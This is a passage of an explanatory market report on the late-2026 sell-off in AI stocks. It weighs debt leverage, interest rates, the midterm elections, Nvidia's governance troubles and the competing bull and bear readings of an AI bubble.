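Debt magnifies the fall in a company's shares when its assets lose value, so a larger fall doesn't mean that the shares were more overpriced. Suppose two companies each have assets worth $100 billion, and one owes $60 billion while the other has no debt. If the assets lose 5% of their value, the debt-free company's shares fall 5%, from $100 billion to $95 billion, while the indebted company's shares fall 12.5%, from $40 billion to $35 billion. CoreWeave's shares could therefore fall much further than Amazon's even if investors had made the same small change to their view of AI data centers.

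Alphabet's share price fell in October after disappointing news, which shows that strong companies' shares can fall too. Alphabet was the only large technology company in which Sarkar and Wells had found an ongoing explosive episode. The fall is consistent with a deflating bubble, but one such fall is weak evidence for their test.

### Interest rates, the elections and Nvidia

Rising interest rates can lower share prices even if the outlook for AI doesn't change. In the valuation example, raising the required return from 10% to 10.7% lowers the company's value by 12%, about as much as the Nasdaq had lost by December 4. Xinhua reported that investors saw a roughly 95% chance that the Fed would raise its main rate by a quarter point the following week.

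But interest rates can't explain the December 4 fall in AI shares. After a weak jobs report that morning, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 5.08% to 5.02%, and traders expected fewer rate increases in 2027. Both changes should have helped these shares. An hour before the close, more companies in the S&P 500 were up than down, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), so the selling was mostly in technology shares.

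The midterm elections are a better explanation for the fall on November 5. Michael O'Rourke, a market strategist, told Reuters that Democrats' wins in races for governor mattered most because they could slow data center construction. Slower construction would mean fewer orders for Nvidia and AMD, which would lower their fundamental value even if AI remained very profitable, but it could help companies that already own data centers by keeping computing power scarce. However, more than half of the Nasdaq's fall from its October record had happened by November 4, so the elections can explain only part of the decline unless investors had anticipated the result.

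Nvidia had its own problems. Jensen Huang had left as chief executive in November and then returned. On December 3, senators questioned him about how advanced Nvidia chips had reached China and about a relationship he had not disclosed. The next day Nvidia confirmed it would file its quarterly report late. It had found a material weakness in its financial controls and blamed senior management for failing to set the right tone, according to National Business Daily's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026), a Chinese market report.

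These problems probably hurt Nvidia's shares, but AMD and Broadcom fell just as far that day. Worries about stricter export controls could have affected all three chipmakers, but would not explain why the stock of Oracle, which has a $300 billion data center contract with OpenAI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years.

### What bears and bulls make of the falls

Bears think the bubble component has started to shrink because investors had paid for growth that isn't arriving. Luke Lango called OpenAI's flat revenue "arguably the worst news we've seen since the sell-off started", because it challenged the assumption that demand for AI grows exponentially. The research firm MRB Partners had already described "a shakeout among the most speculative parts of the theme" on November 5. Bears can also point out that the weakest companies fell furthest, as they would if investors doubted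 that AI revenue could support so much borrowing. The late November rebound gives them little reassurance, since the Nasdaq also had strong rallies during the dotcom crash.

Bulls can explain the same falls without a bubble, by pointing to changes that lower fundamental value, such as higher interest rates and slower construction. Lango himself thought OpenAI's figures probably showed demand shifting to competitors instead of collapsing. Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% on December 4, their seventh straight daily gain. Adam Sarhan, who runs the financial platform MarketTerminal.com, noted that markets had questioned the AI boom before, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). The S&P 500 was still almost 7% higher than in mid-February, when fund managers were already complaining about capital spending.

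The different fortunes of Anthropic and OpenAI support the bulls' view of demand, because a general loss of faith in AI would have hurt both. But this contrast doesn't show that AI shares are fairly priced. Anthropic's market value of roughly $2 trillion is about 25 times its October run rate, so a small change in expected growth could turn its shares from a bargain into a bad investment.
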